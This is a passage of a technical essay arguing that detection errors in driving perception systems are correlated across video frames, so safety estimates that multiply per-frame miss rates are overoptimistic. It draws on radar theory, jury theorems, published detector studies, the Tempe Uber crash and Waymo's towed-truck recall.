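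The effective number describes the variance of an average, which depends only on the correlations between pairs of frames. The chance of five misses depends on how all five frames behave together, which those correlations do not determine. The same holds for elections. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) recounts that different kinds of dependence can have the same correlation between every pair of voters and still produce very different majority accuracies. An effective number helps judge how precisely a test has measured an average, but it cannot replace k in pᵏ.

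### When a majority vote does harm

So far, an object has counted as lost only if the system missed it in every frame. Under this rule, using several frames can never lose an object more often than using one, because k misses in a row cannot be more likely than the first miss alone. A majority vote, however, can lose an object more often than a single frame would.

If a detector misses an object in 60% of frames, independently from frame to frame, a majority vote over nine frames misses it with probability 0.73, and a vote over 99 frames misses it with probability about 0.98. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theory of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, gives the general rule that adding independent votes makes a majority more accurate if each vote is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time.

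This can make the vote worse on average too. Suppose 2% of objects are of this kind and the detector always finds the others. Its miss rate is then 1.2% per frame, but a nine-frame majority loses 1.5% of objects, and a majority over very many frames loses nearly 2%. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states that a majority's error is never more than twice the average error of its voters, whatever the correlation. A majority loses an object only when the detector misses it in at least half the frames, so the average miss rate must be at least half the fraction of objects lost. The same reasoning limits the error of Pai's rule, which fails after seven misses in 12 images, to 12/7 times the miss rate, or 17% at p = 0.1.

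In a long enough window, each object's share of hits settles close to its own hit rate, as long as any other correlation fades with time. A rule that requires hits in a fraction m of frames therefore eventually loses every object whose hit rate is below m. Majority voting permanently loses the objects that the detector misses more than half the time. Aksu proves a matching result, that shared causes of error keep the failure rate of majority voting above a fixed minimum exactly when they can make the voters more likely to be wrong than right.

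Requiring fewer hits makes difficult objects easier to detect but increases false alarms. Suppose frames are independent. If the detector misses an object in 60% of frames, a rule that needs only one hit in nine misses it 1% of the time, while a majority rule misses it 73% of the time. If the false alarm rate at a given spot is 0.01 per frame, the one-hit rule reports an object that isn't there in 8.6% of nine-frame windows, while the majority rule does so in about one in 80 million.

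But false alarms can also persist. If a detector mistakes a life-size picture of a person on a bus shelter for a real pedestrian, it may do so in every frame as the car approaches. The false detection then passes every voting rule, even one that requires nine hits out of nine. The formulas for misses apply with f in place of p and the persistence of false alarms in place of a. Requiring more hits removes flickering false alarms but leaves the persistent ones, and it loses more of the real objects that the detector finds only occasionally.

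### Juries that share their evidence

Condorcet proved in 1785 that if jurors vote independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote, and the probability approaches certainty as the jury grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this prospect of infallibility untenable because jurors' votes have common causes. A secret ballot prevents jurors from influencing each other's votes, but they have still heard the same witnesses and sat in the same heat. Similarly, two video frames can contain the same error even if neither influences the other.

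Theorists tried to repair the theorem by requiring votes to be independent only given their common causes. This creates a tension between independence and competence, described in the encyclopedia as fundamental. For example, when a convincing liar testifies, the jurors' votes may well be independent given all the evidence, including that testimony, but each juror is probably wrong. Across trials in general, jurors are usually right, but their votes are correlated.

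The argument for voting over frames uses a low miss rate averaged over all objects, but it also assumes that errors in different frames are independent, which is most plausible for one object at a time. Unless all objects are equally difficult to detect, an engineer cannot combine that average miss rate with the independence assumption.

A later theorem assumes only that jurors tend to be competent in more cases than not. As the jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the facts of the case point to that verdict, plus half the probability that they are neutral. For a detector, the corresponding limit is the share of objects it finds more than half the time, plus half the share it finds exactly half the time.

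A closer parallel to video is a jury in which everyone sees the same evidence. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this describes arguably all courtroom cases and many expert panels. Condorcet's model assumes that votes are independent given the defendant's actual guilt or innocence, but in a courtroom they usually also depend on the same evidence. More jurors can reduce mistakes in reading that evidence, but they cannot correct for evidence that is misleading. Likewise, extra frames of a motionless scene average out noise but add no new view.

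Condorcet's jury treats both kinds of error as equally bad and decides by majority. If missing a pedestrian is worse than stopping unnecessarily, a braking system can instead brake when a pedestrian is detected in only a minority of frames.

### Radar echoes that change slowly or quickly

Radar engineers worked out in the 1950s how much correlation between observations reduces the benefit of combining them. A pulse radar sends a series of pulses, adds up the echoes from one place, and reports a target if the sum exceeds a threshold. Adding echoes, which engineers call integration, averages out the receiver's electrical noise because the noise differs from pulse to pulse. Echo strength can also vary, for instance when an aircraft turns slightly and its reflecting surfaces line up differently.

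*Probability of Detection for Fluctuating Targets* (Swerling, 1954) calculates detection probabilities for several models of this variation. *Improved Data for the Classical Determination of Radar Detection Range* (Fehlner, 1963) describes the four cases named after Swerling. In cases 1 and 3, the echo strength stays the same for all pulses in one scan and changes before the next. In cases 2 and 4, it changes independently from pulse to pulse. Cases 1 and 2 represent a target with many reflecting parts of similar size, while cases 3 and 4 represent one large reflector, alone or with several small ones.

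Richards (2014), in *Notes on Noncoherent Integration Gain*, compared the average echo strength that steady and fluctuating targets need for a 90% chance of detection and a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. With a single pulse, a fluctuating target of Swerling type 1 or 2 needs an echo about 8 decibels stronger than a steady target, or roughly six times the power. If the echo changes with every pulse, this penalty shrinks to 4 decibels with two pulses and 1 decibel with ten. If the echo stays the same throughout the scan, the penalty doesn't shrink, and is about 8.5 decibels with 100 pulses. More pulses still average out the noise, but if the target reflects weakly during that scan, all 100 echoes are weak.

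The penalty also depends on how reliable the radar has to be. For a 70% chance of detection and a false alarm probability of one in 10,000, the single-pulse penalty is only about 3 decibels. But reducing the chance of missing a case 1 target from 10% to 1% takes about ten times the signal power. Slow variation matters most when the requirement is strict, which is also when multi-frame voting appears most effective if errors are assumed to be independent.

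Changing the radar's frequency between pulses can turn slow variation into fast variation, because a target that reflects weakly at one frequency may reflect strongly at another. Nathanson attributes the benefit to a much smaller chance of having to decide while the signal is at a null. Richards compares sending 480 pulses at one frequency with sending eight blocks of 60, each at a different frequency. With eight blocks, the radar needs only about a third of the signal power for the same performance, because the target has eight chances to reflect well instead of one.

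In *Detection of Fluctuating Pulsed Signals in the Presence of Noise*, Swerling (1957) noted that almost all analyses had dealt with only the slow and fast extremes, and extended the calculation to a wide range of correlations between them. A detector whose errors stay correlated for only a few frames falls within this range. Swerling's four cases have no counterpart to a permanently hard object, because even a slowly varying radar target gets a new echo strength at the next scan. A pedestrian hidden by passing glare similarly becomes easier to detect once the glare is gone, but a truck whose shape the network has never learned to recognise may stay hard to detect.

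## Evidence that detectors repeat their errors from frame to frame

Measuring how often misses persist is simple in principle if annotators have given each object in a video the same identity number from frame to frame. An evaluator finds every miss and counts how often the detector also missed that object in the next frame. Recording how long each run of misses lasts takes little extra work. Several public driving datasets have these labels, including KITTI's tracking sequences and BDD100K, a large collection of dashcam clips.

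But researchers seem to have published few such figures. None of the studies below gives a value of persistence for misses, only one gives run lengths, and none concerns railways. The others report averages, such as the share of encounters with a dangerous miss, or measure something related, such as how long an error in estimated position lasts. These results make it implausible that errors are independent from frame to frame, but they do not give a value for *a*.

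### Errors in runway position that last for seconds

The most direct measurement of correlation over time comes from aviation. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera system that the company Daedalean developed and tested with the US Federal Aviation Administration. One network finds the runway in the image. A second estimates six quantities describing how the runway appears, such as the point where its edges would meet if extended, and conventional software converts these into the aircraft's position. The system processes six images a second.

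For each landing approach, the engineers compared the network's estimates with the true values and calculated how strongly the errors in different frames were correlated. They summarised the result as an integrated autocorrelation time:

τ = 1 + 2 × (the sum of the correlations between frames 1, 2, 3, … steps apart).

τ is roughly the number of frames that must pass before a new reading counts as independent, so n frames count as about n/τ independent readings. Averaged over the real approaches in the training set, τ corresponded to 3.1 and 3.5 seconds for the two coordinates of the meeting point, and 3.4, 3.0 and 2.7 seconds for three angles.

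At six frames a second, three seconds is 18 frames, so a one-minute approach produces 360 frames but only about 20 independent readings. If the correlation falls by a constant factor with each frame, as in the short-memory model, a τ of 18 frames implies a correlation of 0.89 between neighbouring frames.

Values of τ differed widely between approaches. On one approach to Valkaria, an airport in the training set, τ ranged from 0.6 to 1.6 seconds across the six quantities. On one approach to Buochs, which the network had not seen in training, it ranged from 0.6 to 6.0 seconds. Two approaches are too few to tell whether errors generally last longer at unfamiliar airports.

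The calculation also leaves out the most persistent errors, because it first subtracts the average error of each approach. An offset that stays constant throughout an approach therefore has no effect on τ. At one runway, the network's estimates were clearly biased, most likely for lack of training data, so the engineers left that runway out of their error statistics. The omitted runway resembles a hard object, and the three-second figure describes only shorter-lived errors.

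These figures are all for errors in estimated position, which arise only after the system has found the runway. Misses may last for a shorter or longer time than position errors do. When Balduzzi and colleagues calculate how often the tracker loses a runway, they assume for simplicity that misses are independent, and note that a complete assessment would include correlation. With a miss rate of 10% and a tracker that drops the runway after five misses in a row, they calculate a 1.6% chance of losing the runway during five minutes. With a limit of ten misses, the chance falls to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. If the miss rate were still 10% but each miss had a 90% chance of being followed by another, those five minutes would contain on average about 12 runs of at least five misses and 7 runs of at least ten.

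The flight tests in Florida in March 2021 also produced false alarms. Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish between random detections that happen to line up along a plausible path and a real object, such as a stretch of road, that the network repeatedly mistakes for a runway. The tracker accepts an object only after a set number of consecutive detections, which filters out most random detections but not repeated mistakes about a real object. The false alarms in the flight tests were repeated mistakes of this kind, and the engineers attributed them mostly to a lack of data and to a threshold they had chosen to avoid misses.

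### Searching for misses without labels

*Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that searches for misses in driving video without labels, using inconsistencies between similar images. If the detector reports nothing where a tracker expects an object, the system records a possible miss. The system also uses a stereo camera, which takes two images side by side. It transfers each detection from the right image to the corresponding place in the left one and looks for a match there. A separate classifier then tries to distinguish real misses from errors by the tracker or in the transfer.

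The largest test used about 80,000 pairs of images from a video game, at 10 frames a second. For the most accurate of three detectors, the time cue flagged 13,205 misses and the stereo cue flagged 8,572, with only 2,637 in common. On real video from KITTI, the time cue flagged 1,335 misses and the stereo cue flagged 1,509, with 493 in common. Ramanagopal and colleagues conclude that the cues complement each other.

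The counts are much less informative about how long misses last. Each flag stands for one object in one frame, so ten flags could come from ten separate one-frame misses or from one long run of misses that the tracker bridged. The time cue also needs an earlier detection to start from, and Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot flag an object that the detector never finds. Such an object adds nothing to either count, however many frames it appears in.

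The flags unique to the time cue do not solve this problem, because the published totals do not separate the possible reasons a flag was unique. If the stereo cue did not flag a miss, the detector may have missed the object in both images at once, which would mean that the two views shared the error. But stereo matching is unreliable for small objects, and the classifier may have rejected a genuine miss. The researchers also counted two flags as the same miss only if their boxes overlapped by at least 70%, so a poorly placed box could turn one miss into two "unique" ones.

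The overlap is also not enough to determine the total number of misses. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many are caught both times. The same calculation here gives 13,205 × 8,572 / 2,637, or about 43,000 misses. It assumes that all flags are correct, that the two cues work independently and that every miss is equally easy to catch. Neither cue can catch hard objects, so the last assumption is false and the true total could be much higher.

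The study also contains evidence that misses depend on location. The researchers mapped the flagged misses along a route through Oxford, and several intersections had about twice as many per frame as similar-looking ones. Something about those places seems to make detection harder, perhaps trees or the angle of the sun. But a twofold difference contributes little to correlation. If the miss rate were 1% at half of all intersections and 2% at the rest, the resulting correlation between two frames from the same intersection would be only about 0.002. Strong correlation requires much larger differences, such as that between an ordinary car and one the detector almost never recognises.

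### Missed pedestrians, insects and drones

Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024), in *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, counted encounters instead of frames. They used Argoverse, a public driving dataset, and selected 142 encounters in which a pedestrian could move into the car's path. They highlighted 17 of these, or 12%, because the detector either missed the pedestrian completely at a critical moment or drew a badly fitting box. The figure does not apply to commercial systems, because the researchers deliberately chose a mediocre detector that would produce a variety of errors. It also doesn't show how many consecutive frames each error lasted.

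One plotted sequence follows a single pedestrian over time. The detector missed this person from the start of the sequence, when a collision was 3.5 seconds away at current speeds, until the collision was 2.5 seconds away. It then found the pedestrian but lost them again at about 2.25 seconds to collision, when a sudden change in the image motion suggested that something might have blocked the view. If speeds stayed roughly constant, the first run of misses lasted about a second.

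Lyssenko and colleagues describe an initial run of misses as typical of longer encounters, because distant pedestrians are harder to detect. Misses therefore tend to cluster at the beginning, when the car has the most time to react. Lyssenko and colleagues propose finding later misses without labels by extrapolating a pedestrian's position from earlier frames. This method requires at least two recent detections, so it cannot find the first run. The time cue of Ramanagopal and colleagues cannot find hard objects for the same reason.

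*Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video* (Onal and Chen, 2026) comes closest to measuring a conditional error rate. Onal and Chen tested whether the five frames immediately before each test image could be used to correct a detector's errors on bees, bumblebees, hoverflies and moths. The detector failed on 16 of the 95 hoverflies in the test images, often by labelling them as bees. Only one of those 16 errors had correct evidence in the earlier frames that met the researchers' criteria for repairing it.

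If the errors had been independent, the chance of five failures in a row would have been about 3%, even if the detector had failed on half of all hoverflies in the earlier frames. At that failure rate, at least one earlier frame would have been right in nearly all 16 cases, and a majority of the five in about half. With so few cases, the true share of repairable errors could plausibly be as high as 30%, but that is still well below what independent errors would have given.

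The comparison is imperfect because the network had already seen the labelled test images during training, whereas the earlier frames had no labels. This probably made it unusually accurate on the test images. For 19 hoverflies, every reliable earlier detection had the label "bee", but there were only 16 failures, so the network must have identified at least three of these 19 correctly in the test image. The errors that remained after such training may also have been unusually hard to correct. The earlier detections often had very low confidence scores, so the earlier frames often lacked usable evidence rather than containing a confident mistake.

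Onal and Chen also tried several ways of combining scores over time, and none improved accuracy. The best one raised a detection's score if the same insect had scored higher in an earlier frame. Average precision barely changed, from 0.8866 to 0.8863, but the number of reported boxes more than doubled. They point out that their result applies to combining finished detections. A network that processes several frames together might still get useful information from movement.

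*Following the Flow*, the event-camera study mentioned earlier, measures each target's longest run of misses as a share of the time the target was present. The targets are tiny, averaging about 7 by 5 pixels. The researchers mostly plot the results, but they also give the standard deviation across targets, which was 0.28 for one comparison method and 0.15 for their own.

The comparison method had a detection probability of about 69%. If it missed a target in 31% of 100 frames, with each miss independent of the others, the longest run of misses would usually be about four frames, or 4%, and would vary by only about one frame between targets. A standard deviation of 28% suggests that some targets disappeared for much longer than others, although targets that were present only briefly could account for part of it. Performance also varied between scenes, with the new method gaining least in a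 group where many targets moved at once and a few were much faster than the rest.

Ordinary dashcam video provides evidence that detectors briefly lose objects. In tests of *Albireo* on 200 BDD100K clips at five frames a second, 61% of the frames processed by the main detector had no detection matching at least one object the tracker had confirmed. The figure was 56% for each of two other detectors. Keeping such objects in the output for up to two frames raised average precision from 0.577 to 0.617, so many of them must still have been there. However, the detector also ran on more frames in the improved version, which may explain part of the gain.

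These percentages are compatible with a fairly low miss rate. In a street scene with 20 tracked objects, independent misses at a rate of 5% would leave at least one object unmatched in 64% of frames. Some of the unmatched objects had probably left the scene or disappeared behind something. The figures confirm that flicker is common, but because of the two-frame limit they don't measure how often it turns into a long run of misses.

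### Altered road signs seen from a moving car

Consecutive misses would be less of a concern if each error soon ended as the camera moved. Researchers debated a version of this idea in 2017 and 2018, using road signs deliberately altered to mislead a neural network. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed altered signs from different distances and angles, and the network still classified most of the pictures correctly. They argued that a car would misread such a sign only within a small range of distances, so the remaining frames would correct the error.

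In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) tested alterations intended to work from many viewpoints. In video from a moving car, their classifier misread an altered stop sign in 84.8% of frames. Even if the errors in those frames were independent, a majority vote over nine frames would misread the sign about 99% of the time. In a related experiment, several of the same researchers tested a detector, which has to find the sign as well as name it. Outdoors, it missed altered stop signs in 63.5% or 72.5% of frames, depending on the type of alteration.

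The two results are compatible because they concern different signs. A changing viewpoint removes errors that depend on a precise arrangement of pixels, but not errors caused by features that remain visible from every distance and angle. The experiments show that the second kind of error can exist, but they provide little evidence of how often it occurs naturally, since people designed these signs to cause errors. The percentages are averages over frames, so they do not show whether the few correct frames were scattered through the approach or all came at the end, when the car was already close.

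### Five seconds of changing labels in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline from the car's recorded data. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when its radar first detected her, and its lidar provided the later classifications.

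| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | travelling along the next lane |
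| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | moving into the car's path |

The system tracked the woman until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Instead, it switched among three wrong labels. Voting across frames would have confirmed that something was there, but could not have identified her as a pedestrian, because no frame had that label. Counting label changes would make the errors look short-lived, even though the most important one, the failure to recognize a pedestrian, lasted 5.6 seconds.

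The flickering labels also caused a persistent error in predicting the woman's path. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's tracking history and usually assumed that the object was standing still. If the same label lasted into the next reading, the system could use the object's recent movement, but it also assumed that anything labeled a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It therefore alternated between two wrong predictions while the woman walked steadily across the road. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The company later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed.

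The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent the collision by braking within its programmed limits. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay its developers had added because they feared false alarms. The car hit the woman at about 39 miles an hour. The classification errors were only one of several failures that led to the collision. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed the company's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

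### Two cars and one towed truck

A later case involved the same error in two different cars. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, one of its driverless cars hit a pickup truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. Another vehicle was towing the pickup backwards and at an angle. The towing vehicle was driving straight ahead in a turning lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane, where the Waymo car was approaching from behind.

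The towing vehicle drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (2024) quotes Waymo's statement that both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody. The recall covered software released before 20 December 2023. Waymo attributed the collisions to a wrong prediction of how the towed pickup would move, so this case, like the Tempe crash, does not show that a detector missed an object.

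The two collisions with the truck illustrate a common cause of error across vehicles. The second car had its own cameras, lidar and radar, and it reached the truck minutes later, so sensor noise and momentary glare are poor explanations for both collisions. Both cars ran the same software and met the same unusual object. If each pass carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, the chance that two particular passes would both end in one would be one in a million. The second collision is much less surprising if the truck triggered a weakness in the shared software.

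A single event can be strong evidence against a model that gives it a negligible probability. For the approach to a stopped car studied by Salay and colleagues, the probability of 14 misses in a row was roughly 10⁻¹⁵ if misses were independent between frames. At that rate, the chance of seeing even one such run in a million approaches is about one in a billion, so if a fleet recorded one, the independence assumption would almost certainly be wrong.

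Estimating how often such failures occur also requires counting the successes. The Phoenix reports do not include the number of oddly towed vehicles that Waymo's cars had passed safely, and investigators examined the Tempe drive only because somebody died. A fleet operator could supply the missing data by recording every encounter with a difficult object, including those the car handled correctly, and publishing how long each error lasted.

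## How long an object can go unseen before it is dangerous

Premise 2 of the argument is that harm requires k misses in a row. The value of k depends mainly on how many frames a car can fail to detect an object in before it is too late to stop, and this varies greatly between encounters. Misses can also do harm when they are not consecutive.

### From stopping distance to a number of frames

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, towards a pedestrian who is standing in the road and first becomes visible at 40 metres. The car's stopping distance is

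s = v × t + v² / (2b),

where v is its speed, t is the delay between an image and the start of braking, and b is the deceleration. For automated vehicles, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, assume a delay of 0.3 seconds. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a study of pedestrian safety in simulated traffic, takes a deceleration of 7.72 m/s² from the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP. With these values, the car covers 4.2 metres before the brakes act and 12.5 metres while braking, or 16.7 metres in all.

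At 10 frames a second, the car moves 1.39 metres between frames, so it records 17 images before it is too close to stop. If one hit were enough to trigger the brakes, k would be 17, but *CarlaNCAP* requires three consecutive hits to avoid false alarms. The first of them must come by the 15th image, so 15 misses at the start make a collision unavoidable.

In general, a camera that records f frames a second and first sees the object at distance D provides

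N = 1 + f × (D − s) / v

usable images, with the fraction rounded down. If the brake needs h consecutive hits, k is N − h + 1. The table shows how k changes with the situation when h is 3.

| Situation | Stopping distance | Usable images | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h, visible from 40 m | 7.0 m | 40 | 38 |
| 50 km/h, visible from 40 m | 16.7 m | 17 | 15 |
| 50 km/h, visible from 40 m, slippery road (b = 4 m/s²) | 28.3 m | 9 | 7 |
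| 70 km/h, visible from 40 m | 30.3 m | 5 | 3 |
| 50 km/h, visible from 20 m | 16.7 m | 3 | 1 |

In the last case, which could arise when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, even one missed detection is too many. Even perfect detection can come too late. In the system tests in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the emergency brake responded to the pedestrian at the first possible frame in all 25 scenarios, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them, where the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away.

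A faster camera raises k without giving the car more time. At 30 frames a second, k in the worked example rises from 15 to 49, but the pedestrian can still go undetected for only about a second and a half.

The misses also don't have to be consecutive. If the detector misses the pedestrian in every third image, it never produces three consecutive hits, so five misses among the 17 images can prevent braking. Even if misses are independent and p is 0.01, the chance that the three-hit rule fails is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is tiny but still 20 orders of magnitude higher than 0.01¹⁵. Premise 2 can therefore produce a serious underestimate even where premise 3 is true.

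### Why the same gap can be harmless or fatal

A fixed k also implies that danger begins suddenly at the kth miss. In fact, each miss leaves less room and requires harder braking. For a stationary object at distance R, the formula used by Kaul and colleagues reduces to

b = v² / (2(R − v × t)).

In the worked example, the car must brake at 2.7 m/s² if it reacts at 40 metres, 3.7 m/s² at 30 metres and 6.1 m/s² at 20 metres. A car that has lost ten frames may still stop in time, but only by braking sharply enough to alarm its passengers and perhaps the driver behind.

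Kaul and colleagues used recordings from two public driving datasets to calculate how much braking real detection errors would have required. In one sequence, a detector that combines lidar and camera data had no matching detection for a car in the same lane for about 16 seconds, or 160 frames. The required braking never exceeded 2.4 m/s² because both vehicles were slowing to a stop. In a sequence from the other dataset, the same detector missed a car ahead for 38 labelled frames, or 19 seconds at two frames a second. The required braking reached 10 m/s², which is the highest value the method allows and roughly the physical limit.

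Independent errors are also unlikely to explain the 160-frame gap. The detector found 56% of the cars in that dataset. If it had independently missed each car in 44% of frames, the chance of missing a car in all of 160 given frames would have been about 10⁻⁵⁷. Kaul and colleagues count an object as missed unless a detection lies within 2 metres of its centre, so some of these frames may have contained a misplaced detection rather than none. A misplaced detection that persisted for 16 seconds would also be a correlated error.

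Much shorter gaps can be dangerous when vehicles are close together. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examined cases where a car on a highway temporarily fails to detect the vehicle ahead. Gaps of more than 0.4 seconds, or four frames at 10 frames a second, delayed emergency braking and led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared, so the effect of a gap could outlast the gap. On average, braking began 0.6 seconds late. Collisions were less frequent in stop-and-go traffic, but the distance between the vehicles fell below a metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% under normal perception.

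Any rule that waits for several hits uses up some of the time available for braking. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort brake that acts only after consecutive urgent scans. In trials with crossing traffic, it gave an unnecessary command in 1.12% of cases where no collision was coming, but gave no command in 24.2% of 34,663 avoidable collisions. These figures do not show how many of the missed cases were due to waiting for further scans. The designers accept the misses in exchange for few unnecessary commands because they expect the main driving system to deal with any crossing that stays visible for several scans.

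### Long gaps and lost tracks in simulation

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* directly tested which matters more, the share of frames in which an object is detected or the length of the gaps between detections. The researchers connected Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software, to the LGSVL driving simulator. They bypassed Apollo's perception and gave its decision-making software the true list of objects with deliberate errors added.

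In the first scenario, the car approached another vehicle on a straight road and followed it to a red traffic light. The other vehicle's average speed was 7, 10 or 15 metres a second. A two-state Markov chain determined when the software detected the other vehicle. The researchers varied the long-run share of time with a detection from 0 to 100%, and the average time the chain stayed in one state, up to 10 seconds. Because the gaps were random, they ran each experiment at least 30 times.

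The share of runs without a collision rose with the share of frames in which the detector found the vehicle, but stopped rising once the detector found it in about 75% of frames. The longest gap in detection during a run had a much greater effect. A detector that finds the vehicle in 90% of frames might miss every tenth frame, or it might lose the vehicle for ten seconds out of every hundred. A car travelling at 15 metres a second covers 150 metres in those ten seconds, which is how a detector with a high hit rate can still cause a crash.

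In the second scenario, a pedestrian either stood in the middle of the road or walked across it. The researchers first added random errors to the pedestrian's position, with a standard deviation of up to 12% of the distance and 1.5 degrees in direction. These errors made little difference. The car did badly with the standing pedestrian even when the positions were accurate, which the researchers attribute to a weakness in the driving software.

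They then tried to reproduce the failure behind the crash in Tempe. The software received a perfect detection of the crossing pedestrian in every frame, but each time it had some chance of losing the track and treating the pedestrian as a new object. Safety declined as this chance increased. Near 50%, where a track lasts only about two frames on average, the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it failed to predict the collision and did not brake.

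Frequent, brief interruptions were easier to handle than rare, long ones when the car followed a vehicle, but they were dangerous when a pedestrian crossed the road. The vehicle ahead was always in the car's path, so any recent detection was a reason to slow down. The pedestrian was not yet in the path, so the car could predict a collision only from an unbroken series of positions. The detector in this experiment never missed the pedestrian, so counting only misses would have revealed no hazard.

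The experiment tested one version of one driving program with artificial errors, and the 75% threshold may be quite different for other cars. It still shows that a miss rate alone cannot determine whether a car is safe, since the same rate led to different outcomes depending on the length of the gaps in detection.

### Linking single frames to crashes

Salay and colleagues avoid a universal k by defining the dangerous sequences separately for each driving situation. Their safety-case template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), combines a situation, such as approaching a stopped car, with all the sequences of errors that could cause a crash in it. They call each combination a hazardous misperception pattern. The sequences need not be unbroken runs of misses. In one example, the detector misses an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames.

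ISCaP then splits the probability of a crash into three factors:

P(crash) = P(situation) × P(dangerous sequence in that situation) × P(crash after that sequence).

Engineers add up the results for all the listed situations, plus an allowance for unlisted ones. Only the middle factor depends directly on the detector.

For the stopped car, Salay and colleagues derived the dangerous sequence from an interruption in braking. The approaching car brakes gently from 40 km/h and has slowed to about 29 km/h when it is 19.65 metres from the stopped car. If the driving software now loses the stopped car, the approaching car may accelerate at up to 3.02 m/s². After 0.48 seconds, it is travelling at about 34 km/h with 15.5 metres left, and it needs almost all of that distance to stop with emergency braking at 2.86 m/s². A longer interruption would cause a collision. At 10 frames a second, 0.48 seconds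 rounds up to five frames, and adding the tracker's nine gives the total of 14.

Applying this worst case to the whole approach is cautious, because 14 scattered misses are often harmless. According to Salay and colleagues, even two separate runs of nine misses would not cause a crash, because the tracker compensates for them.

Detector tests, however, usually measure errors in single frames, not sequences. ISCaP relates the two with a linking expression, a formula that gives an upper bound on the probability of a dangerous sequence based on the per-frame error rate. Engineers can choose a different expression for each condition that affects perception. In the ISCaP example of locating an oncoming car, the expression may multiply the per-frame error rates together if rain or snow causes the errors, but not if the car's reflective surface causes them.

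The choice of linking expression matters greatly in the stopped-car case. The table compares the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames under three linking expressions, all with the same miss rate of 6.7%.

| Assumption about misses during one approach | Linking expression | Probability of a dangerous sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in every frame | binomial sum from 14 to 55 | 0.0000115 |
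| All frames are misses or none are | p | 0.067 |
| No assumption about dependence | at most 55p/14 | at most 0.26 |

Salay and colleagues use the first expression. The last expression uses the same reasoning that bounded the error of Pai's rule. It holds for any correlation but is far too weak to support a safety case. The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 23,000, entirely because the first assumes independence.

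Dividing the data by condition helps only if the miss rate is roughly constant within each condition. Suppose light rain causes misses in 2% of frames and a downpour causes them in 50%. An engineer who groups both as "precipitation" and uses the average rate ignores a difference in difficulty that makes misses correlated across frames. Even if the two are separated, misses may still be correlated within each, because raindrops on the sensor's cover can obscure the same part of the view for many frames.

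Salay and colleagues considered only one special condition, crowded scenes. They estimate a dangerous sequence in about 1 in 10,000 approaches, and crowded scenes account for 89% of that estimate, though they make up at most 4.3% of the data. The detector missed the car in 4.5% of crowded frames, slightly less often than in other scenes. But there were only 67 such frames, so the allowance for sampling error raised the miss rate used in the estimate to 11%.

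Unusual cars, which Salay and colleagues say need a separate linking expression, could matter more. If one stopped car in a thousand is so unusual that the detector misses it in every frame, such cars add 0.001 to the probability of a dangerous sequence. The estimate then rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and only about 1 of those 11 comes from multiplying the miss rates for ordinary cars.

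*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies ISCaP to the same situation with a camera-based detector and data from BDD100K. It omits the step from frames to sequences and counts every missed car in the relevant area as a crash. With a miss rate of 23%, the resulting probability is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ in the original study.

The paper assumes that every miss leads to a crash and calls this conservative, but at this miss rate it is not. If misses were independent, the chance of at least 14 in 55 frames would be about 40%, well above the 23% single-frame miss rate used in the calculation. A car approaching an obstacle has many frames in which to accumulate misses, and with a poor detector this raises the risk more than the need for multiple misses lowers it.

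### Requirements that limit misses over several frames

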